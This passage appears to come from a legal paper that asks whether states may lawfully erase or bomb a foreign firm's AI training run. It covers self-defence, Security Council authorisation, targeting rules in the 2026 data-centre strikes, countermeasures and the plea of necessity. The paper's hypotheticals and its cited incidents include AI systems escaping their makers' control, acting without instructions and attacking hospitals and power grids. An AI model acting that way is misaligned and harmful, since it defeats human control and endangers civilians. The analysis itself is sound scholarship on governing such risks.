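Attributing an attack to State B is easy if State B orders its system to carry it out, but much harder if the system escapes its makers' control and acts without State B's instructions, like the runaway agents in the earlier hypothetical. State B would then be the source of the harm roughly as the Soviet Union was the source of the fallout from Chernobyl in 1986. No government claimed at the time that the fallout was a Soviet armed attack.

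State A has a fairly good reply. Since September 2001, the United States and some other countries have claimed a right of self-defence against armed groups that act for no state. They say they may use force on another state's territory if its government is unwilling or unable to stop the group, and several relied on this to justify bombing Islamic State in Syria. An AI that chooses targets and plans operations is more like an armed group than a burning reactor, so the doctrine might extend to it.

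Many states reject the doctrine, however, and in its 2004 opinion on Israel's wall in the West Bank the International Court described self-defence as a right against an armed attack by another state. Even the doctrine's supporters require an actual or imminent attack. The doctrine would help State A most if the AI had escaped and was attacking from servers that State B could not switch off. It helps much less while the model is still in training, because State A can still ask State B, which has as much to lose as anyone, to stop the run.

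State A therefore cannot simply add the two dangers together. At least one of them has to satisfy every premise by itself. If State B keeps control, any attack would be State B's own, but it may never decide to attack. If State B loses control, a catastrophe may be more likely, but that catastrophe may not be an armed attack by any state.

State A would probably rely on the last-opportunity test to show imminence. Once a training run finishes, Firm B can copy the weights to other sites, and bombing the original data centre would achieve little. State A therefore has a real deadline for an effective strike, but that deadline does not indicate when State B will attack. Unless the test also requires an enemy committed to attacking, it would permit a strike on any rival about to acquire something that would be hard to take away later.

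State A must also show that nothing less than force would work. It would have to consider negotiation, inspections, and pressure on the companies that supply Firm B's chips. If it could stop the run by erasing it, a missile strike would not be necessary, although the erasure might still be unlawful for other reasons. A strike must also be able to prevent the attack. If Firm B has recent copies of the model elsewhere, destroying the building might delay the project by only a few weeks.

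Proportionality is the easiest premise to satisfy if the others hold. It limits State A to the force needed to prevent the attack, and if the attack would kill everyone in State A, a great deal of force could be proportionate. Proportionality therefore offers little protection against a government that is sincere but wrong about the danger. When the predicted harm is extreme, the main safeguard is the need for evidence that State B will attack soon.

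The argument could succeed in some circumstances. Suppose State B's leaders have ordered an AI-run attack on State A's power grid and hospitals, the system will be ready within days, and State A has proof of the order. Governments that accept anticipatory self-defence would probably let State A strike first. State A's legal case would then rest on evidence of a planned attack, as it would with any other weapon, and a belief that the technology is too dangerous for anyone to build would not strengthen that case.

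### Osirak and Iran

Israel made a very similar argument about a nuclear reactor. On 7 June 1981 its aircraft destroyed Osirak, which Iraq was building near Baghdad with French help. Israel argued that Iraq wanted the reactor to make bombs for use against Israel, and that the reactor would soon start operating, after which an attack could spread radioactive fallout over Baghdad. If Israel had waited, it would have lost the chance to act, as would a state that waited too long to stop a training run.

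The Security Council rejected the argument twelve days later in Resolution 487, which it adopted unanimously. It strongly condemned the attack as a clear violation of the Charter, recognised Iraq's right to develop nuclear technology for peaceful purposes and said that Iraq should receive redress, but it imposed no sanctions on Israel. The United States voted in favour but explained that Israel had not exhausted peaceful means. Britain's representative, echoing Webster, said that there had been no instant or overwhelming necessity. The vote therefore shows that even governments which accepted anticipatory self-defence did not think a reactor under construction was enough to justify it, though it does not prove that every government rejected the doctrine.

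Reactions to the strikes on Iran were much more divided. On 13 June 2025 Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites, missile forces and military commanders, and told the Security Council that it faced an imminent and existential threat. The United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June and claimed to be acting in collective self-defence with Israel.

Israel's supporters could also argue that the two countries were already in conflict, since Iran had fired missiles at Israel twice in 2024. But the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency said his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a weapon, although Iran had enriched more than 400 kilograms of uranium to close to weapons grade. Many international lawyers concluded that no Iranian nuclear attack was imminent.

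Russia, China, Pakistan and most Arab governments condemned the strikes. The leaders of the G7, a group of large Western economies and Japan, affirmed Israel's right to defend itself. Mark Rutte, NATO's secretary general, said he did not think the American strikes broke international law. President Macron of France said they had no legal basis, though he shared their aim. The Security Council adopted no resolution condemning the strikes, and the United States could have vetoed one.

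A government planning to strike an AI project would certainly cite this episode. It is evidence that powerful states will sometimes tolerate preventive strikes on a technology they fear. But it is weak evidence of *opinio juris*, because few of the governments that sympathised adopted Israel's legal argument. The nuclear case was also easier to justify. Iran had promised by treaty not to build nuclear weapons, inspectors had measured its uranium, and physicists broadly agree on how much a bomb needs. AI has no comparable treaty or inspectorate, and there is no accepted way to measure how many weeks a training run is from becoming an attack.

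### Security Council authorisation

The Security Council could authorise a strike that self-defence would not permit. Under Article 39 of the Charter, it must first determine that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It may then impose sanctions under Article 41, or authorise force under Article 42 if it considers sanctions inadequate.

A threat to the peace need not be an armed attack, or even anyone's fault. In 2014 the Security Council applied the term to the Ebola outbreak in West Africa. The Council could therefore act against an AI project because the developer might lose control of it, without deciding whose attack that would be or how soon it would come. For a government that sincerely fears an accident, going to the Council fits the danger much better than claiming self-defence.

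Security Council authorisation is hard to obtain because a resolution needs the votes of nine of the Council's fifteen members, and any of the five permanent members (Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States) can veto it. The Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain on some resolutions about peaceful settlement, but not on sanctions or force. The most advanced AI developers are in the United States and China, and each of those governments could therefore veto action against a project on its own territory. Authorisation of force is realistic mainly against a project in another country that no permanent member wants to protect.

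A veto does not give State A permission to act alone. When the United States and Britain invaded Iraq in 2003 after giving up on a new resolution, they did not claim that a threatened veto had released them from the Charter. They argued that earlier resolutions already authorised the invasion, and most governments disagreed. A permanent member can also veto any resolution condemning its own strike, which may spare it sanctions but does not affect whether the strike was lawful.

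### What an army may hit once a war has begun

Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* explains that once State A and State B are at war, the law of armed conflict binds the aggressor and the victim equally.

An army may attack an object only if it is a military objective. Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, defines the term, and states outside the treaty also accept that definition. The object must make an effective contribution to military action by its nature, location, purpose or use. Destroying, capturing or neutralising it must also offer "a definite military advantage" in the circumstances at the time. An object that fails either condition is a civilian object.

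Data centres usually become military objectives, if at all, because of how armed forces use them. In *Bombing Clouds*, Buzatu (2026) argues that commercial sites supporting military AI may sometimes qualify. But an army's contract with a cloud company does not make every building the company owns a target. According to Just Security, the particular site has to serve the armed forces, or be certain to do so later. Past use is not enough. If State B's army once trained a targeting model at a site that now hosts only online shops, State A can't justify attacking the site by citing that training.

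Future use is more controversial. Schmitt, in Just Security's *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target* (2026), requires reliable evidence that the enemy intends to use the object for military purposes, not just that it could be converted. Ronald Alcala and Hitoshi Nasu of the US Military Academy go further in the Lieber Institute's *Dual-Purpose Objects* (2026), arguing that servers with the specific capabilities to serve a military interest could qualify before any army has used them, as long as destroying them offers a definite military advantage.

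This disagreement matters for AI developers because a large computing cluster can train a customer-service model one month and run battlefield simulations the next. On the wider view, almost every leading developer's data centre could therefore be a target in a war. Schmitt's view seems sounder, because if capability could stand in for evidence of intent, the second condition would be almost the only protection for civilian computing.

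The United States also claims that armies may attack objects that sustain an enemy's war effort economically, such as oil for export. On that view, an AI company might become a target because it paid a large share of State B's taxes. According to Schmitt's article, most states and commentators reject this view because the link between revenue and fighting is too remote.

Sources also disagree about how backup copies affect the military advantage of destroying a server. Alcala and Nasu think destroying one server might offer no definite advantage if State B's army keeps the same data at several sites. Just Security treats the advantage as definite but small, so backups matter mainly when the attacker weighs that advantage against the expected civilian harm. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), likewise holds that the advantage must be assessed without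 regard to backups.

### Shared buildings and erased data

Most cloud sites that an army uses also have civilian customers. Lawyers call such sites "dual-use", but the law classifies them only as civilian objects or military objectives. On the prevailing view, once part of a building meets the test for a military objective, the whole building is one. Schmitt holds the minority view that the rest remains civilian if the attacker can identify the military part and precisely strike only that part.

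The attacker must still obey the wartime rule of proportionality. Unlike its namesake in self-defence, this rule compares the expected civilian harm with the expected military advantage and forbids attacks in which the harm would be excessive. Just Security describes two views of what the attacker must count inside a shared data centre:

- The United States and Israel treat an indivisible building as a single target, so the loss of civilian servers inside it does not count as civilian harm.
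- The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes and interprets the law of war, would include the civilian servers. It would also require the attacker to take feasible precautions to spare them, which might mean disabling the military systems by a cyber operation instead of bombing the site.

On either view, the attacker must consider foreseeable harm outside the building. This includes the deaths of hospital patients if the hospital depends on the site and patients are likely to die when the site fails. Customers' trouble with a banking app does not count unless it leads to physical harm such as severe hunger. Lawyers have not settled whether a loss of function without physical consequences ever counts. The attacker may also know little about which services a site supports, because cloud companies rarely publish that information.

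Whether the data itself is an "object" is a separate question. Lieber Institute's *Ukraine Symposium* (2024) notes that the treaties do not define the term, and that Russia has used more than fifteen types of data-destroying software during its war in Ukraine. Most of the Tallinn Manual's experts thought data was not an object because it is intangible, and Israel agrees. But France would protect civilian content such as bank and medical records. According to CCDCOE's *Military objectives*, lawyers also disagree about whether an operation that only manipulates data is an "attack".

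Suppose State A erases a commercial training run in State B during a war. If data is an object, the unfinished model is civilian property, and State A may destroy it only if it meets the test for a military objective. If it is not, the ban on attacking civilian objects does not protect the model, and State A may be free to erase it if this causes no physical damage. It would be strange for the law to protect a cheap server but not the $300 million model stored on it. But treating all data as objects would restrict much minor wartime hacking that governments do not now regard as attacks, so the French approach of protecting important civilian content is a reasonable middle course.

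### The Amazon strikes in the Gulf

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel again attacked Iran, which fired drones and missiles at neighbouring states. On 1 March Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services data centres in the United Arab Emirates. A third Amazon site, in Bahrain, was damaged soon afterwards, possibly by a drone that landed nearby. The strikes caused fires and power failures, and firefighting did further damage. Banking and food-delivery apps stopped working for people in the Emirates, and service there was still disrupted on 11 March.

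According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, Amazon concluded in September that it could not restore data stored only at two of the sites, though most customers had resumed operations elsewhere from backups or surviving copies.

Iranian state television claimed that the Revolutionary Guards attacked "to identify the role of these centres" in the enemy's military and intelligence work. This is a poor justification, because an attacker has to establish that a target is military before striking it. Just Security found no public evidence that any army was using the sites. The American armed forces buy cloud services from Amazon, but their rules generally require contractors to keep government data in the United States or on military property. The strikes were unlawful if the centres had no present or almost certain future military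 use. If they had such a use, outsiders know too little to judge whether the civilian harm was excessive.

Moffet and Travers, in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, conclude more firmly that the Iranian strikes were likely war crimes. They are more cautious about the American and Israeli bombing of at least two data centres in Tehran on 5 March, because they lack information, but they think such strikes risk being indiscriminate. Just Security's caution about the Amazon sites seems better founded. The legality of a strike depends partly on what the attacker reasonably believed at the time, and Iran may have had private evidence. Still, Iran has published nothing to support its claim, and its own explanation suggests that it was unsure.

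### The strikes on Yandex

In September 2026 Russia struck data centres in Kyiv. Sputnik's *Russia Strikes Data Centers to Cripple Digital Backbone of Ukraine’s Military Command* (2026) reports the Russian Defence Ministry's claim that two of them processed and transmitted information for the Ukrainian army. If true, this could satisfy the test, but Sputnik is Russian state media and offers no evidence. It also quotes a retired colonel who expected the strikes to damage Ukraine's economy and affect its approach to negotiations, but neither effect is a military advantage in the legal sense.

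Ukraine replied in October with drone strikes on three data centres belonging to Yandex, Russia's largest internet company, in Sasovo, Kaluga and Vladimir. According to CNA's *Ukraine’s drone strikes on Russian data centres may change how we see*, Yandex's traffic fell by 94 per cent, and its users had severe trouble with email, search, navigation, ride-hailing and financial services. Kyiv Independent's *Russian ministry recommends underground data centers following Ukrainian drone strikes* reports that between 8 and 18 October Ukrainian drones also hit a site belonging to the social media company VK and another that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was building. A Sberbank official said the attack had not affected the bank's operations.

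Damage to Russian AI is less certain. The Council on Foreign Relations expected a setback because Yandex's three supercomputers, which used American chips that Russia can't easily replace, were in the data centres that Ukraine struck. But TechRadar's *Putin says Russian companies can now use foreign data centers* reports that all three are believed to have survived.

Ukraine's stated aim was to disrupt Russian military planning and communications, according to a Politico report reproduced in Fakti's *Data Center Strikes*. That is a legitimate military purpose if the sites were really used for such planning and communications. An unnamed official gave Politico a different reason, saying Ukraine wanted to show that "both sides can play in this game". Retaliation would not justify attacking civilian sites, because Russia and Ukraine have both joined Additional Protocol I, which forbids reprisals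 against civilian objects.

President Zelensky also suggested that the strikes had reduced Russian bot activity on social media, though independent researchers found no evidence that they had disrupted disinformation campaigns. Kubo Mačák, a specialist in the law of war, told Politico that a data centre could be a lawful target if it stored military intelligence or ran military AI tools. According to UA.News' *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex data centers caused disruptions in Russia*, hosting bots or propaganda accounts would not be enough by itself. Joseph Jarnecki of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, thought the strikes were probably unlawful. Both men were commenting on limited public facts, and the answer depends on how each building was used for the Russian army.

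Russia's response may make future cases harder to decide. According to TechRadar, a decree now requires data centre operators to reserve 10 per cent of their capacity for emergency government use, which the state can claim at 24 hours' notice. Government use is not necessarily military use, so on Schmitt's view the decree does not make every Russian data centre a lawful target. But a commander who took Alcala and Nasu's wider view might cite the decree as evidence of what the sites are for.

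### Why wartime targeting rules do not permit peacetime sabotage

Bombing Firm B's data centre in peacetime would violate the ban on force unless State A had a ground such as self-defence, even if the site would be a lawful target in a war. The law of armed conflict limits what armies may attack, but gives no state a right to start fighting. The bombing would itself start an armed conflict, as Iran's strikes did with the Emirates and Bahrain, so State A would also have to obey the rules on targets.

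Safety-motivated sabotage is also hard to justify under the targeting rules. State A wants to stop Firm B's model because it may be dangerous later, but a lawful wartime attack has to weaken the enemy's military action. Ending a commercial training run that State B's army neither uses nor plans to use would not do that. So even in an existing war, State A could not bomb Firm B merely because it thought the research reckless.

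Armies at war also erase each other's data and disable each other's networks, but this is not evidence that states may do so in peacetime, when the rules on sovereignty and intervention apply in full. A war with State B does not let State A attack data centres wherever State B's army rents computing power. UNIDIR warns that the cloud services an army relies on may be spread across neutral countries, and that a belligerent may feel compelled to strike them there. A neutral state's territory is generally off limits to both sides, though some governments claim an exception when the neutral state is unwilling or unable to stop one side from using it for military operations.

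## Countermeasures and necessity: whether preventing a catastrophe excuses sabotage

Acting to prevent a catastrophe is not a defence in itself. If erasing Firm B's training run violated State B's sovereignty or the ban on intervention, the erasure was unlawful unless State A has an excuse that international law recognises. For operations short of force, the excuses that might apply are consent, countermeasures and necessity.

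State A would have to prove its excuse. The International Law Commission explains that a state alleging a breach must normally establish it, but a state relying on an excuse must justify its own conduct, often because it alone knows the relevant facts. This burden is harder to meet when the sabotage is covert, because a government cannot plead that it had to erase the training run while denying that it did so. Its best evidence may also be intelligence that it does not want to publish.

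### Consent

Under Article 20 of the Articles on State Responsibility, one state's act is not wrongful toward another state that has validly consented to it, as long as the act stays within the limits of the consent. Two states could consent in advance, for example, by signing a treaty that caps the size of training runs and lets each of them disable any larger run on the other's territory. Permission to disable a run would not cover copying the model's weights.

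The Commission's commentary requires a state to have actually and freely expressed its consent. State A therefore cannot argue that State B would have agreed if it had understood the danger. State B also cannot consent for another state, so if Firm B rents its computers in State C, State A may need State C's permission too. A treaty would also have to settle whether State B could withdraw its consent at the last moment, when it would most want to do so. No such treaty exists, so State A will usually need another excuse.

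### What a countermeasure requires

A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act, short of force, that a state takes against another state to make it end its own earlier wrong. Article 22 recognises the excuse, and Articles 49 to 54 set the conditions:

- **A prior wrong.** State B must already have committed an internationally wrongful act against State A. If State A is mistaken about this, it has no excuse.
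- **The right aim.** State A must be trying to make State B stop or repair the wrong, not to punish it.
- **A demand.** State A must first call on State B to comply. It must normally also announce the countermeasure and offer to negotiate, though it may skip this step when it urgently needs to protect its rights.
- **Proportionality.** The countermeasure must be commensurate with the injury that State A has suffered.
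- **Reversibility.** As far as possible, State A must act in a way that lets it go back to respecting State B's rights afterwards.
- **No force.** A countermeasure cannot breach the Charter's ban on force or certain other basic rules, such as those protecting fundamental human rights.

State A must also stop its countermeasures once State B complies. According to ComplexDiscovery, NATO allies agree that a countermeasure need not be of the same kind as the breach it responds to, so a state could use a cyber operation to respond to a breach that had nothing to do with computers.

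Britain said in 2018 that it is not always obliged to give notice before a countermeasure against a cyber intrusion, because notice could expose sensitive capabilities. That is a fair reason to withhold notice, but a completely secret countermeasure makes little sense, because State B cannot respond to pressure if it thinks Firm B lost the run through a technical fault.

Demanding that State B halt its AI programme can turn sabotage into coercive intervention. A demand made as part of a lawful countermeasure is different because it covers only what State B already has a legal duty to do.

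The *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* case (1997) shows how strictly the International Court of Justice applies proportionality. Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed in a 1977 treaty to build a system of dams on the Danube, and in 1989 Hungary stopped work on its part. Czechoslovakia responded by damming the river on its own territory and diverting most of the water. The Court found that Hungary had broken the treaty, but held that the diversion was disproportionate because it deprived Hungary of its fair share of the river.

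Erasing a training run is also hard to reconcile with the reversibility condition. If no other copy exists, State A cannot give Firm B its work back. Blocking the run for a few weeks would be easier to defend.

### Whether State B does wrong by allowing the project

State A can justify its operation as a countermeasure only if State B has committed a wrong. Firm B's research is not State B's own act, and no general treaty forbids it. State A would therefore have to argue that State B breached a duty to restrain a dangerous company on its territory. Two old cases support such a duty.

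In *Corfu Channel* (1949), the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible after two British warships struck mines in its waters. The Court did not find that Albania had laid the mines, but it concluded that Albania must have known of them and had given no warning. It said that every state must not knowingly allow its territory to be used for "acts contrary to the rights of other States". This statement is usually cited as the source of the due diligence duty.

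The *Trail Smelter* arbitration, decided in 1938 and 1941, concerned a private smelter in Canada whose fumes damaged crops and forests in Washington State. The tribunal held Canada responsible and said that no state may permit such use of its territory when the harm is serious and shown by "clear and convincing evidence". Lawyers now call this the no-harm rule. In *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros*, the International Court of Justice repeated that states have a general obligation to ensure that activities under their control respect the environment of other states.

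Neither case fits Firm B very well. Training a model does not violate State A's rights the way mines in a shipping channel do. Any violation would come later, when the system attacked something. *Trail Smelter* is closer because it involved a private business doing something otherwise lawful, but the no-harm rule grew out of disputes over pollution and shared rivers. The Commission's 2001 draft articles on preventing transboundary harm cover activities that risk causing harm through their "physical consequences". They expressly include a low probability of disastrous harm, which is how many people would describe the danger from advanced AI. It is much less clear that they cover harm that travels through computer networks.

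Governments also disagree about whether due diligence binds them in cyberspace. France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan say that it does. Britain and the United States hold that it does not yet, Israel broadly shares their view, and New Zealand has said it is not yet convinced. If the British or American government sabotaged Firm B and cited State B's lack of diligence, it would be relying on a duty that it does not accept in cyberspace. The governments that accept the duty mostly describe it as one to stop harmful cyber operations launched from their territory, and a training run is not such an operation.

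Timing is also a problem, because under Article 14 of the Articles on State Responsibility, a state that must prevent an event breaches its duty only when the event happens. The Court applied this rule to genocide in 2007, in a ruling quoted in a United Nations collection of rulings on the Articles. It held that the duty to prevent genocide arises as soon as a state learns, or should have learned, of a serious risk. But if no genocide follows, the state is not responsible, even if it could have acted and did nothing.

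If the same applies to AI, State A could not take a countermeasure until the catastrophe had begun. State B would have a duty to act while the danger was growing, but it would not yet have committed the breach that countermeasures require.

State A has a partial answer, because some duties of prevention require particular steps. In 2015 the Court held that Costa Rica had broken international law by building a road beside the San Juan River without first assessing the environmental risk, although Nicaragua had not proved that the road caused it significant harm. State A might likewise argue that State B had to assess Firm B's project, or at least regulate it, before anything went wrong. *From Compute to Coercion*, a conference abstract, describes measures such regulation could include, with states requiring cloud and computing providers to identify their customers, keep records, report defined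 high-risk activity and sometimes suspend access. It addresses AI-enabled cyber operations, influence operations and surveillance rather than runaway systems, and it proposes these measures as a way to carry out due diligence where the duty applies, not as existing law.

Even if State B had neglected a duty of this kind, State A's countermeasure would have to aim at getting State B to carry out an assessment or adopt a regulation, and be commensurate with the lack of one. State A might be able to suspend its duties under a technology agreement with State B, but it probably could not destroy $300 million of work over the failure to commission a study.

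If State B had joined a treaty capping training runs and knowingly let Firm B exceed the cap, State A could point to a clear breach without proving that the model was dangerous. It could demand that State B enforce the cap, and consider proportionate countermeasures if State B refused. Until such a treaty exists, safety-motivated sabotage will seldom qualify as a countermeasure.

### The plea of necessity

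A plea of necessity does not require a wrongful act by State B, so it suits State A's complaint much better than countermeasures do. The Commission traces the plea through several old disputes, including the *Caroline* affair. Lawyers usually cite *Caroline* on self-defence, but the Commission treats it as a case of necessity from a time when the law on force was quite different.

A more helpful precedent for State A is the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian oil tanker that ran aground off Cornwall in 1967, outside British waters. After other remedies failed, Britain bombed the wreck to burn the remaining oil. Britain offered no legal justification but stressed the extreme danger, and no state protested. Like State A, Britain wanted to prevent a disaster by destroying foreign private property. But the oil was already spilling, and the ship was a wreck in international waters, whereas State A's target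 is a working business in another country.

Under Article 25, a state may plead necessity only if its act was "the only way" to "safeguard an essential interest against a grave and imminent peril". The act must not "seriously impair an essential interest" of the state it wrongs or of the international community as a whole. The plea also fails if the state has "contributed to the situation of necessity", or if the rule it broke excludes it.

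The conditions for pleading necessity are deliberately strict, to prevent abuse. The International Law Commission's classic example of abuse is Germany's occupation of Luxembourg and Belgium in 1914, which Germany tried to justify as necessity. While the Commission was still drafting its articles on state responsibility, Britain warned that the plea would be "open to very serious abuse" (Lahmann 2023, *The Plea of Necessity in Cyber Emergencies*). The International Court of Justice nevertheless accepted in *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* that necessity is part of customary law.

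CCDCOE's *Plea of necessity* quotes eight governments that accept the plea for cyber operations, or at least do not rule it out: the Czech Republic, France, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland. Japan says little more than that Article 25 applies. Others go into detail:

- **Germany** says that large-scale functional impairment can be a grave peril without physical injury, and that a state may act before it knows where an operation came from.
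- **The Netherlands** requires a danger that is imminent and "objectively verifiable". Its examples are the loss of virtually the entire internet and severe shocks to financial markets.
- **Norway** would in some conditions let a victim disrupt a hostile operation that uses computers in a third country, even if this violates the third country's sovereignty.
- **France** says that the measures must remain peaceful.

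In most of these texts the peril is a cyberattack, and none discusses a foreign company's research. Norway, however, says that the peril need not be "cyber in nature", so its position allows State A to make its argument. But a state that accepts the plea in general would have to go much further to accept it for a model that is still being trained.

### An essential interest

The requirement of an essential interest is the easiest condition for State A to meet. The Commission does not define the term, but its examples include the safety of a civilian population, the environment and the survival of the state. Germany regards protecting citizens from serious physical harm as an essential interest of every state. If State A fears that an uncontrolled system will kill large numbers of people, it has an essential interest in preventing those deaths.

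The answer is less clear if State A mainly fears that State B will keep control of the system and become dominant. A state may regard its independence as essential, but it has no right to remain as powerful as its neighbours. To satisfy Article 25, State A would have to show a threat to its independence or its people, not only to its relative power.

### A grave and imminent peril

The most relevant case is *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros*, in which Hungary claimed a "state of ecological necessity", arguing that the dams would damage groundwater, wildlife and the wells that supplied two-thirds of Budapest's water. The Court accepted that these were essential interests but rejected the plea. It said that uncertainty alone, however serious, could not establish a peril. Hungary had repeatedly spoken of "uncertainties" and asked for more research, and its own Academy of Sciences had reported that forecasting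 the effects would require at least five years of monitoring.

The Court accepted that a distant peril could be "imminent" if its realisation was "certain and inevitable" when the state acted. This helps a state that acts to prevent a slow disaster scientists can predict reliably, but not one that acts to prevent an AI disaster, because scientists disagree about whether it will happen at all.

The International AI Safety Report of February 2026, written by more than a hundred experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes wide disagreement about how likely people are to lose control of AI systems. It concluded that systems at the time lacked the abilities to pose that danger but were improving at relevant skills, such as working without supervision. State A could also cite the incidents van Benthem discussed in 2026, in which companies' AI agents acted without instructions.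 Those incidents are evidence that AI systems sometimes do serious things their makers did not intend, but they don't establish that Firm B's next model will cause a catastrophe.

State A's best reply is that "peril" means risk, so it need not show that the deaths are likely. If someone loads one chamber of a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder and points the gun at a crowd, everyone in the crowd is in peril, even though the gun will probably not fire. On this view, a well-supported one-in-six chance that a model will kill millions is a grave peril.

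This reply has some support in the Court's statement that "peril" evokes the idea of risk. The Commission likewise accepts that informed experts may disagree, and that some uncertainty does not necessarily defeat the plea if the evidence reasonably available at the time clearly establishes the peril. But anyone can work out the odds with a revolver by counting the chambers, whereas experts disagree about the probability of an AI catastrophe. State A cannot clearly establish a risk of one in six if equally qualified people put it at one in ten thousand.

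General surveys of expert opinion are therefore weak evidence for the plea, whatever their results. State A would have a stronger case with evidence about the particular project, such as Firm B's own test results, a record of near misses, or a warning from State B's regulator. It would need to collect this evidence before acting, because successful sabotage removes any chance to observe whether the danger was real.

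Anyone who thinks a small chance of human extinction deserves more weight than the certain loss of a fishery will find this result unsatisfactory. The test in Article 25 is not probability multiplied by harm. If it were, any government could excuse almost any breach by imagining a sufficiently terrible outcome. Requiring strong evidence probably makes the law too slow for some real dangers, but without that requirement each government could decide for itself whether its fears justified a breach.

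### The only way

Lahmann shows that most pleas of necessity in international courts have failed on the condition that the act be the state's only way to protect the interest at stake. He quotes the jurist James Crawford, who wrote that "only" means only. In *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* the International Court of Justice thought that Hungary could have put gravel back into the riverbed or purified river water for Budapest, and that the higher cost of purification did not matter. A tribunal that rejected Argentina's plea over its financial crisis remarked that there are "always many approaches" to such a crisis.

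State A would have the same peaceful alternatives that it must consider before using force in self-defence, such as negotiation and inspections. It could also offer to pay Firm B to stop. The Commission says that a lawful alternative defeats the plea of necessity even if it is more expensive. A government that would risk a confrontation to erase a $300 million training run should therefore explain why it did not first make such an offer.

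Critics think courts have been too harsh on states that plead necessity. Lahmann reports two arguments by Federica Paddeu and Michael Waibel. The first is that a complex crisis usually needs several measures at once, so no single measure can be the only way to resolve it. The second is that judges know things in hindsight that the government did not know at the time. Lahmann thinks the first argument matters less for cyber incidents, which usually have one identifiable source, but agrees that judges should consider only what the state could reasonably have known.

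AI risk has features of both kinds of case. Firm B's training run is a single source that State A can identify. But if a dozen developers are a few months behind, erasing one run does not remove the peril, and State A's problem looks more like the complex crises that Paddeu and Waibel have in mind. State A must then either argue that Firm B is uniquely dangerous, which requires evidence that the others are not, or argue that the whole field is dangerous and explain how sabotaging one company protects anybody.

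Lahmann suggests that states prepare an emergency plan that escalates from purely defensive measures to intrusive ones, and that a state which openly follows its plan should get the benefit of the doubt. Before intruding, it should normally also notify the state where the threat originates, unless this would be futile or make things worse. In the AI case, State A would normally have to warn State B first. State A may fear that a warning would only make Firm B hide copies of the model, and if it had evidence for this, it would have a good reason not to warn.

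### State B's own essential interests

State A must not seriously impair an essential interest of State B. If Firm B is training an ordinary commercial model, erasing the training run probably does not do that. State B could argue otherwise if its defence or public services depended on the model. Designating Firm B as critical infrastructure would strengthen that argument but not settle the question.

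The text of Article 25 appears to make this an absolute limit. The Commission's commentary is more flexible, requiring that the interest State A relies on outweigh all others on a reasonable assessment. The difference matters if Firm B's model is central to State B's defence but would also endanger the whole world. On the literal reading, State A's plea fails if the sabotage seriously weakens State B's defence. On the commentary's reading, the survival of everyone, including the people of State B, could outweigh that harm. The commentary's reading seems more sensible in such an extreme case, but State A would still have to prove the danger.

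### Racing to build the same technology

A state cannot plead necessity if it contributed to the peril, which is a particular problem for the governments most likely to consider sabotage. In *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* the Court said that Hungary could not have relied on necessity even if a state of necessity had existed, because Hungary had helped to bring the situation about. It had signed the treaty, asked in 1983 for slower work and in 1989 for faster work, and then stopped work three months later.

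If State A subsidises its own developers and urges them to finish before Firm B, State B can argue that this pressure led Firm B to take risks with safety. According to the Commission, a State's contribution to the situation defeats a plea of necessity only if it is "sufficiently substantial and not merely incidental or peripheral". A few university grants made years earlier would not be enough. Leading one side of a race probably would be, at least if State B could show that Firm B hurried because of it.

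State A might reply that it did not cause Firm B's technical mistakes, or that its own project is safer. Lahmann notes that Paddeu and Waibel would also require some fault, such as negligence, and that tribunals are divided on this. If fault is required, State A could argue that it raced responsibly. But a government that considers the technology dangerous enough to sabotage abroad will struggle to argue that it was blameless in rushing to develop the same technology at home. State A could also have reduced the peril without sabotage, by offering to stop its own project if State B stopped Firm B's.

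MAIM assumes that rivals in a race will sabotage each other, so its main participants would be badly placed to plead necessity. A country with no advanced AI industry would have a much better claim, but it would often lack the means to carry out the operation and might ask a more capable ally for help. Lahmann considers it unresolved whether an unaffected state may assist a state in necessity. The ally could hardly claim to be unaffected by a global catastrophe, though, and if it was also racing, it would have to account for its own contribution to the danger.

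### Force and compensation

On the usual reading, necessity cannot excuse a prohibited use of force. Article 26 rules out necessity and every similar excuse for breaches of a peremptory norm, meaning a rule from which no state may depart, and most lawyers consider the ban on aggression such a norm. The Commission adds that Article 25 does not cover conduct that the rules on force already regulate, because those rules have their own exceptions, such as self-defence. Some writers argue that only the ban on aggression is peremptory, so necessity might excuse a small use of force, but this is a minority view. State A therefore could not plead necessity for bombing Firm B's data centre (Case 6) or for destroying most of its hardware by cyber means (Case 4).

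State A may still owe compensation even if its plea succeeds. Article 27 leaves open whether a state must compensate for material loss that its excused act caused, and Hungary accepted before the Court that necessity would not release it from compensating its partner. Compensation seems fair, since Firm B may have done nothing unlawful and State A saved itself at Firm B's expense. It is also a modest test of sincerity, because a government that truly believes it has prevented millions of deaths should not object to paying $300 million.

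### Working through the erased training run

In Case 3, State A erases Firm B's training run without damaging any machines. Assume that this violates State B's sovereignty, as it does on the strict view, and that it is not a use of force. State B has broken no treaty and no duty of diligence, so State A cannot call the erasure a countermeasure. Assume also the following facts, which are about as favourable to a plea of necessity as one could reasonably hope for:

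- Firm B's own tests, which independent experts from several countries have checked, indicate that the model will escape control within days and attack hospitals and power grids abroad.
- State A has shown State B the evidence and offered to pay for a halt, but State B has refused, and nobody else can act in time.
- Firm B has no other copy and would need a year to repeat the run, which would give governments time to agree on safeguards. No other developer is close to building a similar model.
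- No public service or armed force in State B depends on the model.
- State A has no comparable project and did not help Firm B to build this one.

The plea of necessity probably succeeds on these facts. The peril is grave, close and well documented, State A has tried the alternatives, and State B loses nothing essential. If the plea succeeds, the erasure is not an internationally wrongful act, so State B may not respond with countermeasures, though it could still ask for compensation. Because necessity lasts only as long as the peril, State A could not use the same plea to erase Firm B's later and safer models.

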